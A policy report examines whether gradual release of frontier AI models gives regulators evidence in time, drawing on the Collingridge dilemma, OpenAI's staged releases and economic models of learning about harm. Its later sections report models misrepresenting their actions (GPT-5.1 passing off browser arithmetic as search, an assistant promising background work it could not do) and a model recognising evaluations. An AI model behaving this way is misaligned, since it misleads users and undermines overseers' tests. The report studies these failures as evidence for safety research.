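# Whether iterative AI deployment gives regulators the evidence they need in time

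## The dilemma, and the claim that gradual release resolves it

Iterative deployment means releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems and using the lessons from each release to prepare for the next. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has made the practice central to its public account of safety. It argues that nobody can foresee in a laboratory all the harms a new system will cause, so it is safer to release AI in small steps, with time to notice and correct problems.

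Much AI policy depends on whether gradual release works. If each release of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) gives governments evidence about its dangers while those dangers are still manageable, governments can reasonably wait for that evidence before they write rules. If the evidence arrives late, or reaches only the company, waiting risks letting the dangers become unmanageable before governments act.

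### Too early to know, too late to change

The problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is easy to change, nobody knows its effects, and by the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted how they would affect city air. By the time anybody could measure the pollution, whole economies depended on cars.

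The dilemma is that regulators lack information about a technology early on and lack control over it later. Harms depend on how people use the technology, and early on they have not yet used it in those ways. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how regulators lose control as people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and as groups with an interest in its continuance form and obstruct change. Solving one problem does not solve the other, because better research does not make an entrenched industry easier to control, and the power to shut a technology down does not help regulators know when to use it. Any solution must therefore provide the information while regulators still have control.

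*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a Technology Liberation Front blog essay, calls the dilemma in a sense a restatement of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to develop faster than law. That captures only part of the dilemma, because even a legislature that could pass a law in an afternoon would not have known in 1908 which law to pass.

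The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" that AI policymakers now face. Capabilities grow quickly, but evidence about risk comes slowly. A government can act on weak evidence and perhaps entrench a useless or harmful rule, or it can wait for stronger evidence while society stays exposed.

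One difference from Collingridge's version is that rules can become entrenched too. Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded its rival Anthropic, makes this point in remarks about those years, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Clark warns that people who imagine future risks judge their timing, scale and severity badly, and that "policy is a ratchet", meaning that governments seldom give up a power once they hold it. Early action therefore has irreversible drawbacks of its own, and anyone arguing for it has to explain why they are worth accepting.

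The other difference is the source of the ignorance. In Collingridge's example, car-makers and officials shared the same ignorance. Bengio and colleagues trace the evidence dilemma partly to gaps in science, such as tests that predict real behaviour poorly, and partly to information asymmetry: developers know what safety problems arose in development and how their models did on internal tests, much of which they do not disclose. Time may close the gaps in science, but it does not by itself give regulators the information that developers have not disclosed.

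### How OpenAI came to make the claim

OpenAI's use of staged release goes back to GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into gibberish. OpenAI withheld the full version, citing the danger of malicious use, and gave a demonstration version to a few news outlets. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that many academic researchers thought the fear was overblown and some suspected a publicity stunt.

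OpenAI released larger versions in steps over the year. Partway through, its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* listed what the company had learned. One lesson was that developers could coordinate, though with difficulty. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet publicly released a model of the largest size. A second lesson was that synthetic text could convince human readers, which OpenAI took from a study by its research partners Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University. The delay gave OpenAI time to learn both, but the lessons came from talking to other laboratories and from an experiment, not from watching the public use the model.

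In November OpenAI published the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and its code. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its plan. *GPT-2 1.5B release* explained that the company wanted to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release, which might help the developers of more powerful models.

In 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI extended the argument from one model to the development of AI as a whole. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening and to put regulation in place. *Our approach to AI safety*, which the company published in April, added that laboratory work cannot predict every way people will use or abuse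 a system, so learning from real use is essential to making later systems safer.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, gives the fullest version of the argument. It describes two ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do all the cognitive work a person can, might arrive. In a "discontinuous" world, AI jumps from toy problems to changing the world. Developers can then learn little about the dangerous system from today's systems, and can only practise for it by treating current models with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI says it treated GPT-2 this way. In a "continuous" world, AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now believes the world is continuous, and concludes that in such a world "deployment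 aids rather than opposes safety".

The argument depends heavily on each system resembling the last, because experience with earlier systems may mislead if a new one can do something of a different kind. OpenAI concedes some of this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems". It also acknowledges that some future model may pose unacceptable risks, in which case it might test the model in controlled settings or limit it to trusted users. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little.

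Collingridge, who had little interest in forecasting and wanted decisions that people can make in increments and easily undo, might have recognised the method. According to Genus and Stirling, a good decision under ignorance is insensitive to error, meaning that people discover and remedy a mistake quickly and lose little in between. Collingridge called the cost of applying the remedy the "control cost". It is fairly low for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, since the developer can alter or withdraw it. It is high for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. GPT-2 was an open-weight model by the end of its staged release.

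But Collingridge also wanted the people affected by a technology to help decide whether each next step went ahead, and iterative deployment doesn't give them that role. Trial and error, Collingridge wrote in 1992, "requires mutual co-ordination between disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". When an AI company deploys iteratively, it takes the step, reads the results and decides on the next one itself. On Collingridge's account, competition makes this worse because rivals race to perfect one line of development and stop examining the alternatives.

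OpenAI's tone had changed by the autumn of 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes that time is running out to establish safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it, and judges that "the greater risk now is waiting too long". This is a developer's account of Collingridge's second shortage, the loss of control. *Intelligence as a Utility*, an issue of OpenAI's policy newsletter, likewise urges protections for children before AI becomes "fully embedded in everyday life".

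Lehane calls for mandatory national safety requirements and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane also says that OpenAI now supports some California bills it had not endorsed before, and gives "the recent jump in capabilities" as the reason. A jump does not fit easily with the continuous world. Iterative deployment also promises a different kind of reason, evidence of harm to users, whereas OpenAI responded to what its models could do before any such harm had been tallied. The company's own pauses had a similar basis. *Pacing our model development*, another 2026 OpenAI newsletter, reports that the company had slowed some of its most advanced training runs because its research indicated what future models might be able to do.

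### How much caution the policy permits

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and took part in the decisions about GPT-2, praised most of the 2025 document soon after it appeared but objected to its account of the history. In posts that Nolan quotes, Brundage wrote that GPT-2's release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. Brundage said that many security experts thanked OpenAI for its caution, and that none of this caution rested on a belief that AGI would come in a sudden leap.

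Brundage was defending a decision that Brundage had helped make, which is a reason to check the claim against the 2019 documents. They support most of the claim, including the incremental release and the published lessons. OpenAI's wish to provide a test case for more powerful models sounds like the rehearsal the company described in 2025, though one can rehearse for a gradual future as well as a sudden one. The opposition between caution and learning that the 2025 document sets up is harder to find in the 2019 documents.

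The dispute over GPT-2 affects how people judge calls for delay now. If holding GPT-2 back was based on a mistaken theory, then anyone who now asks for delay seems to be repeating the mistake. If it was an early case of iterative deployment, then delay is an ordinary part of the policy that a company can adjust, like the size of each step and the number of people who get access. A company could hold a model for nine months, or give it to a hundred vetted users first, and still be deploying iteratively. Calling a policy "iterative deployment" leaves all three choices open, as well as what finding would stop the next release.

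Brundage's deeper worry was that the document seemed to set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". Brundage called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". Clark's ratchet supports the opposite view, and GPT-2 gives it some force, since the feared flood of abuse never came. Still, OpenAI found that out by releasing the model slowly, and the episode doesn't show how much evidence to demand about a model that might do serious damage. The more evidence is required before anyone acts, the more it matters how well and how quickly releases produce it, because the releases continue in the meantime.

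### Three claims in one

OpenAI's case conflates three claims that can be true or false independently. The first is that the developer learns how people misuse a model and builds better safeguards into the next. The second is that society adapts, as schools change their exams and banks learn to expect forged voices. The third is that regulators get evidence good enough to base a rule on.

In the 2025 document, iterative deployment is meant to improve OpenAI's own understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and put the benefits of AI into people's hands. Policymakers appear in a separate list of ways the company helps the wider field, where OpenAI says it will "work in public" so that they and others can learn from its experience. In his 2023 essay, Altman promised policymakers time. They can do little with that time without evidence to base regulation on, and neither text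 describes how the evidence will reach them.

The first two claims can hold while the third fails. Suppose a developer notices people using its model to write extortion letters, closes their accounts and trains the next model to refuse. The developer has learned, and the next model is safer. But if the developer tells nobody, a regulator learns nothing and cannot tell whether a competitor's model has the same fault.

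Adaptation can also happen without officials noticing. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes how defenders can use AI to find and patch weaknesses in software, and sets out a plan to support organisations that could not otherwise afford the tools. A hospital that patches its systems this way is safer whether or not any official learns what the weakness was. Successful adaptation may even reduce the public evidence of harm, because harms that a company or its customers absorb lead to fewer complaints.

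OpenAI's own policy proposals support the separation. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) backs state laws on public reporting of safety incidents and of evaluations for catastrophic risk, and suggests that policymakers consider a wider system of incident reporting. If release alone put evidence into regulators' hands, such laws would add little. The rest of the inquiry concerns this third claim and does not dispute that OpenAI has learned a great deal from its users.

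### From release to rule

For a release to produce a rule through evidence, six things have to happen.

1. Use: people put the system to work, in enough numbers and for enough purposes that the harmful ones turn up. A model that stays inside the company gives outsiders nothing to observe.
2. Harm: some of that use injures somebody. The injury may follow within minutes, or after years, or only once most of a society has adopted the technology.
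3. Detection: somebody notices the injury. It might be the victim, a doctor, a bank, or the staff who monitor the developer's service.
4. Attribution: somebody connects the injury to AI, and if possible to a particular system or feature. The target of a fraudulent email can rarely tell whether software wrote it.
5. Report: whoever has made the connection tells a body with the power to act, in enough detail for that body to check it.
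6. Action: the regulator decides what to do, and a rule takes effect.

The evidence lag is the time between a system's release and the point when a regulator has evidence good enough to act on. Making the rule then takes more time. Each step between a harm and the regulator adds delay and loses some of the remaining cases. If people detected half of all harms, traced half of those to AI and reported half of what they had traced, a regulator would hear of one in eight. These fractions are made up for illustration, since nobody has good figures for the real ones. The reported cases would also be an unrepresentative sample. Quick, visible injuries with an obvious culprit are the most likely to reach the regulator, so an official who reads only the reports will think AI's harms are more immediate and obvious than they are.

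The evidence that arrives must also establish whether the harm exists, how large it is, what causes it, and which remedy works. Bengio and colleagues give examples of evidence that establishes only some of this. Criminals' use of AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. For employment, the cause is harder to establish. There are signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations that AI can partly do, such as writing, but no effect so far on overall employment, and a weak market for beginners can have several explanations.

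A regulator needs more of the four answers for some actions than for others. A public warning may need only good grounds for thinking the harm exists. Before imposing an expensive duty on every developer, an official should also know roughly how much harm there is and whether the developers' systems are causing it. Evidence about remedies is the hardest to get from release alone. Bengio and colleagues found little of it for the safeguards now in use, and years of complaints about a harm will not show which safeguard would have prevented it. Somebody has to change a safeguard and compare what happens with and without the change.

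## Formal models of learning about harm through adoption

In a 2025 interview, Altman said of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) opens with this remark and is one of several papers in which economists work out when it would be true. Their models leave out most of the steps between a product's release and a new rule. They typically assume a "planner", an imaginary decision-maker who wants what is best for society and learns of a harm as soon as it appears. This is unrealistic, but it lets economists calculate exactly how likely harm must be before the lessons of a release stop being worth the risk, a threshold that the debate about iterative deployment usually leaves vague.

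### Learning by doing, in two periods

The simplest model is from *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024). A planner decides how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Adoption, x, runs from 0 (nobody uses AI) to 1 (everybody who could use it does). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. The technology is harmful with probability µ, in which case each unit also does damage d. Because d is greater than b, a planner who knew that AI was harmful would not adopt it. The planner multiplies second-period payoffs by a discount factor δ, which is slightly less than 1.

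The planner learns by doing, meaning that harms come to light because people use the technology. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner sees this in the first period is x itself. A harmful technology at 30 percent adoption has a 30 percent chance of giving itself away, and at full adoption it is certain to. When the planner sees nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of harm from µ to

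µ(1 − x) / (µ(1 − x) + 1 − µ).

The numerator is the probability that AI is harmful and nobody has noticed. The denominator adds the probability that it is harmless. For any x above zero, the result is smaller than µ. This is the assumption that "no news is good news", under which a period without observed harm always lowers the estimated probability that AI is harmful. Gans also assumes there are no false alarms, so any observed harm proves that AI is harmful.

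For example, let b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A planner who cannot learn compares the benefit, b, with the expected damage, µd, and adopts if µ is at most b/d, or 0.25.

In the next case, the planner can learn from adoption and reverse it. Full adoption in the first period is worth b − µd on average. It also reveals whether AI is harmful, so the planner keeps AI in the second period only if it is harmless, which is worth δ(1 − µ)b today. The total is positive if µ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), about 0.39. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would make the limit 0.61, but the draft's own expression for the payoff gives a plus.) At µ = 0.3, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 from the second. So a planner who would have refused AI on its expected merits should adopt it everywhere to learn whether it is harmful.

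This is about as good a formal argument for "ship and learn" as exists, but it is a poor argument for gradual release. At µ = 0.3, a clean record changes the planner's decision only if adoption reached at least 22 percent. After a smaller trial the planner would still refuse AI, so the trial would have caused a loss without affecting the decision. Above 22 percent, the payoff keeps rising up to full adoption. In the reversible model, the best choice is therefore either full adoption or none.

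In a commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans gave the public milder advice, recommending more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. This advice fits better with the other half of the model.

### When adoption cannot be undone

Suppose the planner can raise adoption in the second period but never lower it. Full adoption still reveals the truth, but the planner can no longer do anything about it. Partial adoption reveals less and leaves something to save. For a planner who will adopt fully after a clean first period, the expected payoff is

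(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first part is what adoption would be worth if nobody learned anything. The second part is the value of learning. With probability µx the planner discovers harm and spares the remaining 1 − x of society a net loss of d − b. The value of learning is zero when x is 0, because the planner has learned nothing, and when x is 1, because nobody is left to spare.

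The first-period adoption rate that maximises the payoff is 1/2 + (b − µd)/(2δµ(d − b)), capped at 1. At µ = 0.2 that is about 0.69. (The draft prints a different formula here too, which would give 0.94.) Full adoption is best only while µ is at most b/((1 + δ)d − δb), about 0.15. When µ is between 0.15 and 0.25, the prospect of learning makes partial adoption better at first, whereas a planner who could not learn would adopt fully at once. The gain in this example is modest, since at µ = 0.2 the best partial adoption is worth 0.43 and full adoption 0.38.

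Irreversibility makes an optimistic planner adopt more slowly, but a pessimistic planner may still adopt in order to learn about harm. When µ is above 0.25, a planner who could not learn from adoption would not adopt at all. With learning, the payoff expression still favours adopting at a rate of 40 to 50 percent until µ reaches about 0.29, and favours no adoption above that.

Gans (2025), the version published in *Economic Policy* under the same title, keeps the general conclusion that learning by doing favours faster adoption, more so where people can reverse it. The meaning of "reversible" therefore matters a lot. In the paper's formal model, x measures adoption, so reversal means undoing the changes people made when they adopted AI. This is slower than withdrawing an AI model, which may be easy but doesn't restore the staff a customer dismissed or the exams a school redesigned.

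### If harm surfaces slowly

Gans's model assumes that a harmful technology, if fully adopted, causes visible harm within one period. This report's own extension relaxes that assumption by setting the chance of seeing harm to s·x, where s is between 0 and 1. When s is 1, this is the original model. A low s means that the harm usually takes longer than one period to appear or be recognised.

The quantity s measures the chance that a recognisable pattern exists at all by the end of the period, not the share of injuries that people report. If a technology injures thousands, a regulator who hears of only one case in eight still hears of hundreds.

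After a period with no observed harm, the probability of harm becomes µ(1 − sx)/(1 − µsx). If µ = 0.2 and adoption is full (x = 1), this lowers the probability from 0.2 to zero when s = 1, but only to about 0.18 when s = 0.1. Universal use without observed harm is therefore very weak evidence of safety when s is this low.

The limits on µ move as well:

| Highest µ at which full first-period adoption is best | s = 1 | s = 0.1 |
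|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Learning, reversible adoption | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Learning, irreversible adoption | 0.15 | 0.23 |

When signals are slow, both limits move back towards 0.25. If adoption is reversible, nearly all of the reason to hurry disappears. The pessimist at µ = 0.3, who stood to gain 0.43 over the two periods, would now still put the probability of harm at 0.28 after a first period with no observed harm. That is too high to continue, so the first period brings a loss of 0.2 with no later gain to offset it.

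In the irreversible row, weaker evidence permits *more* adoption because holding back was only worthwhile for evidence that would arrive in time to use, and now it probably won't. (With more than two periods, waiting could regain some of its value.) Weak evidence from use is therefore not by itself an argument for caution. The decision then depends on the prior, µ, which has to come from laboratory tests, theory, or experience with similar technologies. People who disagree about µ before release will still disagree after it.

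More clean periods help, but slowly. If each one had an independent one-in-ten chance of revealing the harm, it would take eight of them at full adoption to bring µ from 0.2 to below 0.1. This calculation overstates how much early clean periods show about a harm with a fixed latency, the time between exposure and injury. If the latency is ten years, s is zero for the first nine, so those nine clean years provide no information about that harm.

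The practical danger is that someone mistakes a slow signal for a fast one. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a closely related problem they call "weak optimism". A firm privately learns about a technology's harms while developing it. The harms are rare and extreme, like a pandemic or a market crash, so usually nothing happens, and each uneventful step leaves the firm just confident enough to take the next. A regulator with the same beliefs would have stopped. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under a wide class of policies, including a simple tax on each unit of development, society's worst-case loss has no upper bound. A hard quota prevents this because it limits development however confident the firm has become.

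### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) recommend nearly the opposite of what Gans advises in his reversible case. Much of the difference comes from their assumption that evidence about harm arrives over time, regardless of how many people use the technology.

In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With some probability, the new technology leads to a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If there is going to be a disaster, it has the same chance of happening each year until it does. Some sectors that have switched by then cannot switch back. The paper's example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

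As in Gans's model, confidence that the technology is safe grows as time passes without bad news. Here, though, that evidence arrives without any exposure to the technology, so it makes sense to gather some before committing. The best path starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds the others as confidence grows, typically slowly at first and faster later.

In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20 percent and assume that, if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's gross output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. On these figures, 20 years without a disaster lower its probability only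 from 20 percent to about 8, which helps explain the slow pace.

The paper's best-known result is that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows in proportion to capability, so a technology that improves quickly also becomes dangerous quickly. Fast growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a few years' delay matters little. But the result holds only when damages are large. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the output gained, faster growth speeds up adoption.

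The figures of 40 and 60 years follow from a handful of inputs and are not forecasts. The 20 percent is twice the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, a doubling meant to allow for lesser misuses. Acemoglu and Lensman say there is huge uncertainty about the parameters.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning does not depend on adoption. They defend this as a simplification that is "not unreasonable", because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread use. That seems fair for a danger that a security researcher can demonstrate on one machine, but it is harder to accept for harms that work through people's behaviour. Gans calls learning without adoption "lab learning" and argues that it carries over when the same process operates outside the laboratory, but that it can miss what happens once students, employers or voters adjust to a technology.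 Acemoglu and Lensman partly concede the point. They leave for future work the possibility that people could learn from early adoption in a few sectors, and note that such adoption might also increase the risk.

In practice, firms decide when to adopt the technology, not the model's planner. They bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too early and sometimes in the wrong order. For example, disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman show that regulators can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, if they have some idea in advance which sectors those are.

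### A trial before release

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer first chooses whether to sell to everybody or only to a sample of users as a trial. In the second period, it decides whether to sell to everybody or withdraw.

The chance that the trial is informative rises with the size of the sample, but with diminishing returns. If κ is the number of users that guarantees an informative result, a sample of n users produces one with probability (n/κ)^α, where α is below 1. When α is one half, a sample of 25 percent of κ has a 50 percent chance of being informative, and a sample of 1 percent has a 10 percent chance. In Gans's model, a 1 percent release has a 1 percent chance.

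Because the first few users teach so much under this curve, some trial is always worth running when the risk is too high for immediate full release. In Gans's model, by contrast, small trials are useless to the planner. Which curve is right surely depends on the harm. A hundred testers may well discover that an AI model gives dangerous instructions, but they will not discover how it affects an election.

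Without regulation, the developer tests on more people than the planner would, because it ignores most of the harm to outsiders and expects that harm to be smaller than the planner does. It also releases fully in some cases where the planner would withdraw.

The usual economic remedy would be a tax equal to the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works only if the developer and society agree about the risks. A developer that is sure nothing will go wrong expects to owe nothing, so a tax charged after the damage does not slow it down. A tax charged in advance would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, but nobody can observe a developer's beliefs, so all of them would claim to be pessimistic. A limit on quantity does work. The regulator caps the size of the trial, looks at the results, and then approves full release or orders withdrawal.

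The mechanism that Guerreiro and colleagues describe is iterative deployment in which someone other than the developer decides on the next step. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a trial that a firm chose for itself. It shows that a developer may limit release voluntarily, but it lacks the outside decision in their mechanism because Anthropic kept control over wider release.

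Guerreiro and colleagues make two assumptions that favour the trial. The first is that everyone, including the regulator, sees its results. The second is that harm in the first period differs from long-run harm only by random noise that averages zero, so a trial is as likely to exaggerate the danger as to understate it. If a harm took a long time to appear, every short trial would understate it, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

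The two-stage policy also requires release to be reversible. Guerreiro and colleagues model irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, and the policy then only allows algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbids the rest. In Gans's model, the planner can still gain from a partial release when adoption is irreversible, because people who have not yet adopted can choose not to.

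### Scale and time together

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing and learning by waiting in a single model. In the model, information depends on how far a firm has scaled up the technology and how much time has passed. More of either never reduces what people know.

Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that a short, wide release and a long, small pilot may together reveal less than wide use over a long time would, because some side effects become visible only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough.

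Suppose, purely for illustration, that a product injures one user in 100,000, five years after first use. A pilot with 1,000 users that runs for five years will most likely find nothing, since it should expect a hundredth of a case. A million users over one month will find nothing either, because nobody has used the product for long enough. A million users over five years should produce about ten cases. Both of the cheaper studies come back clean, and putting them together does not help. (With AI there is the further difficulty that few products stay unchanged for five years.)

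Koh and Sanguanmoo then consider how to regulate a firm that cares less than society about the harms, or gains more from success, and that may know things the regulator doesn't. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may have scaled the technology by each date. The regulator raises the cap when the evidence permits. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and may do as it likes.

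They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm might learn and however its preferences differ from society's within the class they consider. The intuition is that the firm is more eager than the regulator. If it stays below the cap, it probably has bad news or expects some, and a more cautious regulator with the same information would also have wanted to wait. If it reaches the cap, the reason might be good evidence or disregard for other people, and the regulator cannot tell which. The cap limits the damage if the reason is disregard. A tax below the cap would only distort the firm's response to what it learns.

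A second theorem shows that, for a technology with a finite number of levels, this is the only policy with this guarantee that is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has reason to abandon it halfway. Time-consistency matters because the rule is supposed to loosen and tighten over many years, under industry pressure to remove it.

The result depends on the assumption that a firm can stop scaling but cannot reverse it, so scaling slowly preserves the option to stop at a lower level of adoption. If adoption were easy to undo, the case for the cap would be much weaker, and Gans's argument for speed would regain its force. In an extension, Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slow scaling may also allow time to develop remedies, which may be harder to apply once a technology is widespread.

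The cap also adapts only to what the regulator knows. The firm may learn a great deal from its customers, but that affects the cap only if it reaches the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set such limits and how anyone would monitor them.

They also write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a lot. Inferring safety from the lack of harm so far is reasonable for harms that would have shown within three years. But it is little evidence so far about harms that need long exposure at scale, as their own example of the late side effect illustrates.

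### One technology, one verdict

All four models have a single technology with one hidden fact about it. In Gans's model, AI is either harmful or not, and this doesn't change from the first period to the second. Guerreiro and colleagues follow one algorithm from trial to release. Acemoglu and Lensman let the technology improve and the damage grow with it, but whether a disaster will happen is fixed at the start. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the "level" can represent development as well as deployment, but a technology that is good at one level is good at every level.

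A clean record is valuable in these models because it concerns the same technology the planner is about to use more of. Under iterative deployment, the next system differs from the last. If the new system can do something its predecessor could not, it has a new µ, and the old record lowers that µ only to the extent that the two systems would do harm in the same way. None of the four models has a term for this overlap.

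Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, comes closer in one respect, by separating the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which accumulates month by month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one "whose properties nobody yet knows". A pause stops only the second danger. But the only catastrophe Gan considers is a loss of human control over AI. Gan's regulator doesn't know how productive safety research will be, and it learns nothing about the hazards of the next model from customers' experience with the current one.

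## What wide use reveals that tests before release miss

Gans's model assumes that using a technology reveals its harms. This assumption has good support for AI systems that people talk to, beginning with simple arithmetic about rare failures.

### Rare failures

Suppose a failure occurs with probability p each time somebody uses a system, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is

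1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs once per million uses on average, 10,000 tests have about a 1 percent chance of producing it at least once. A service with 100 million uses a day will produce it about 100 times a day.

The same formula can be used to estimate how high the failure rate could be when tests find no failures. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below that number, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which on the same service would mean 30,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

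Public safety tests cover far fewer requests than wide use does, so they can miss rare failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all 520 could still fail one time in 174. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, it would have a 59 percent chance of a perfect score, and at one in 10,000 the chance would be 95 percent. A perfect score is somewhat weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because test writers tend to produce many prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts to a template and a modest correlation between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

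But Kaur also shows that release adds little when a failure is common enough to find in testing. If a failure occurs 1 percent of the time, 299 tests have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

Nor does finding a one-in-a-million failure require releasing a system to everybody. If the service above gave a new model to 1 percent of its users, they would produce a million uses a day, and within three days there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one failure. The curve is steep at first and then flattens, much as Guerreiro and colleagues assume for their trials. The arithmetic therefore favours a limited release over none, but it is a much weaker argument for going straight to full release. (Somebody still has to recognise one bad conversation among three million, and a hundred cases are easier to spot than one.)

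Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For one request, the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about one in a million to about one in five. When a model is widely used, people repeat and rephrase requests in this way without anyone planning it.

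### Uses that nobody tested

Running more tests helps only if the tests resemble what people will do. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular test sets with about 9,000 real user queries and found the test prompts were at least three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Unless testers have reason to think a model handles both kinds of prompt alike, a clean result on the test prompts sets no limit on its failure rate on real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, however, so the test sets may still represent deliberate attacks fairly well.

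Conversations also last longer than most tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68 percent of the safety benchmarks it reviewed use single, isolated exchanges. Some failures cannot occur in a single exchange. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI used AI models to search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood had worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. In one, the assistant kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked in ambiguous terms for a spreadsheet macro and got code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained.

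Giving a model new tools creates more ways for it to behave unexpectedly. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 habitually used its web browser to do sums while presenting this to the user as a search, which the company calls "calculator hacking". This is not an obvious behavior to test for before release.

A model may be able to detect even a well-designed test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked it which came from evaluations. It identified at least 98.9 percent of the records from each group of conventional tests, and mistook 5.4 percent of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results will be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues report that some error-prone models have matched more reliable ones on benchmarks,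 which implies that some harms surface only in deployment.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. The model ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could watch how outside developers used it in their products. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) compared the misuse OpenAI had expected with the misuse it encountered.

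OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations (organised campaigns of misleading political content) and for malware written with Codex, its coding model. It later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some promoted dubious medical products through spam, and others role-played racist fantasies. The company had failed to foresee some kinds of misuse and underestimated how common others would be.

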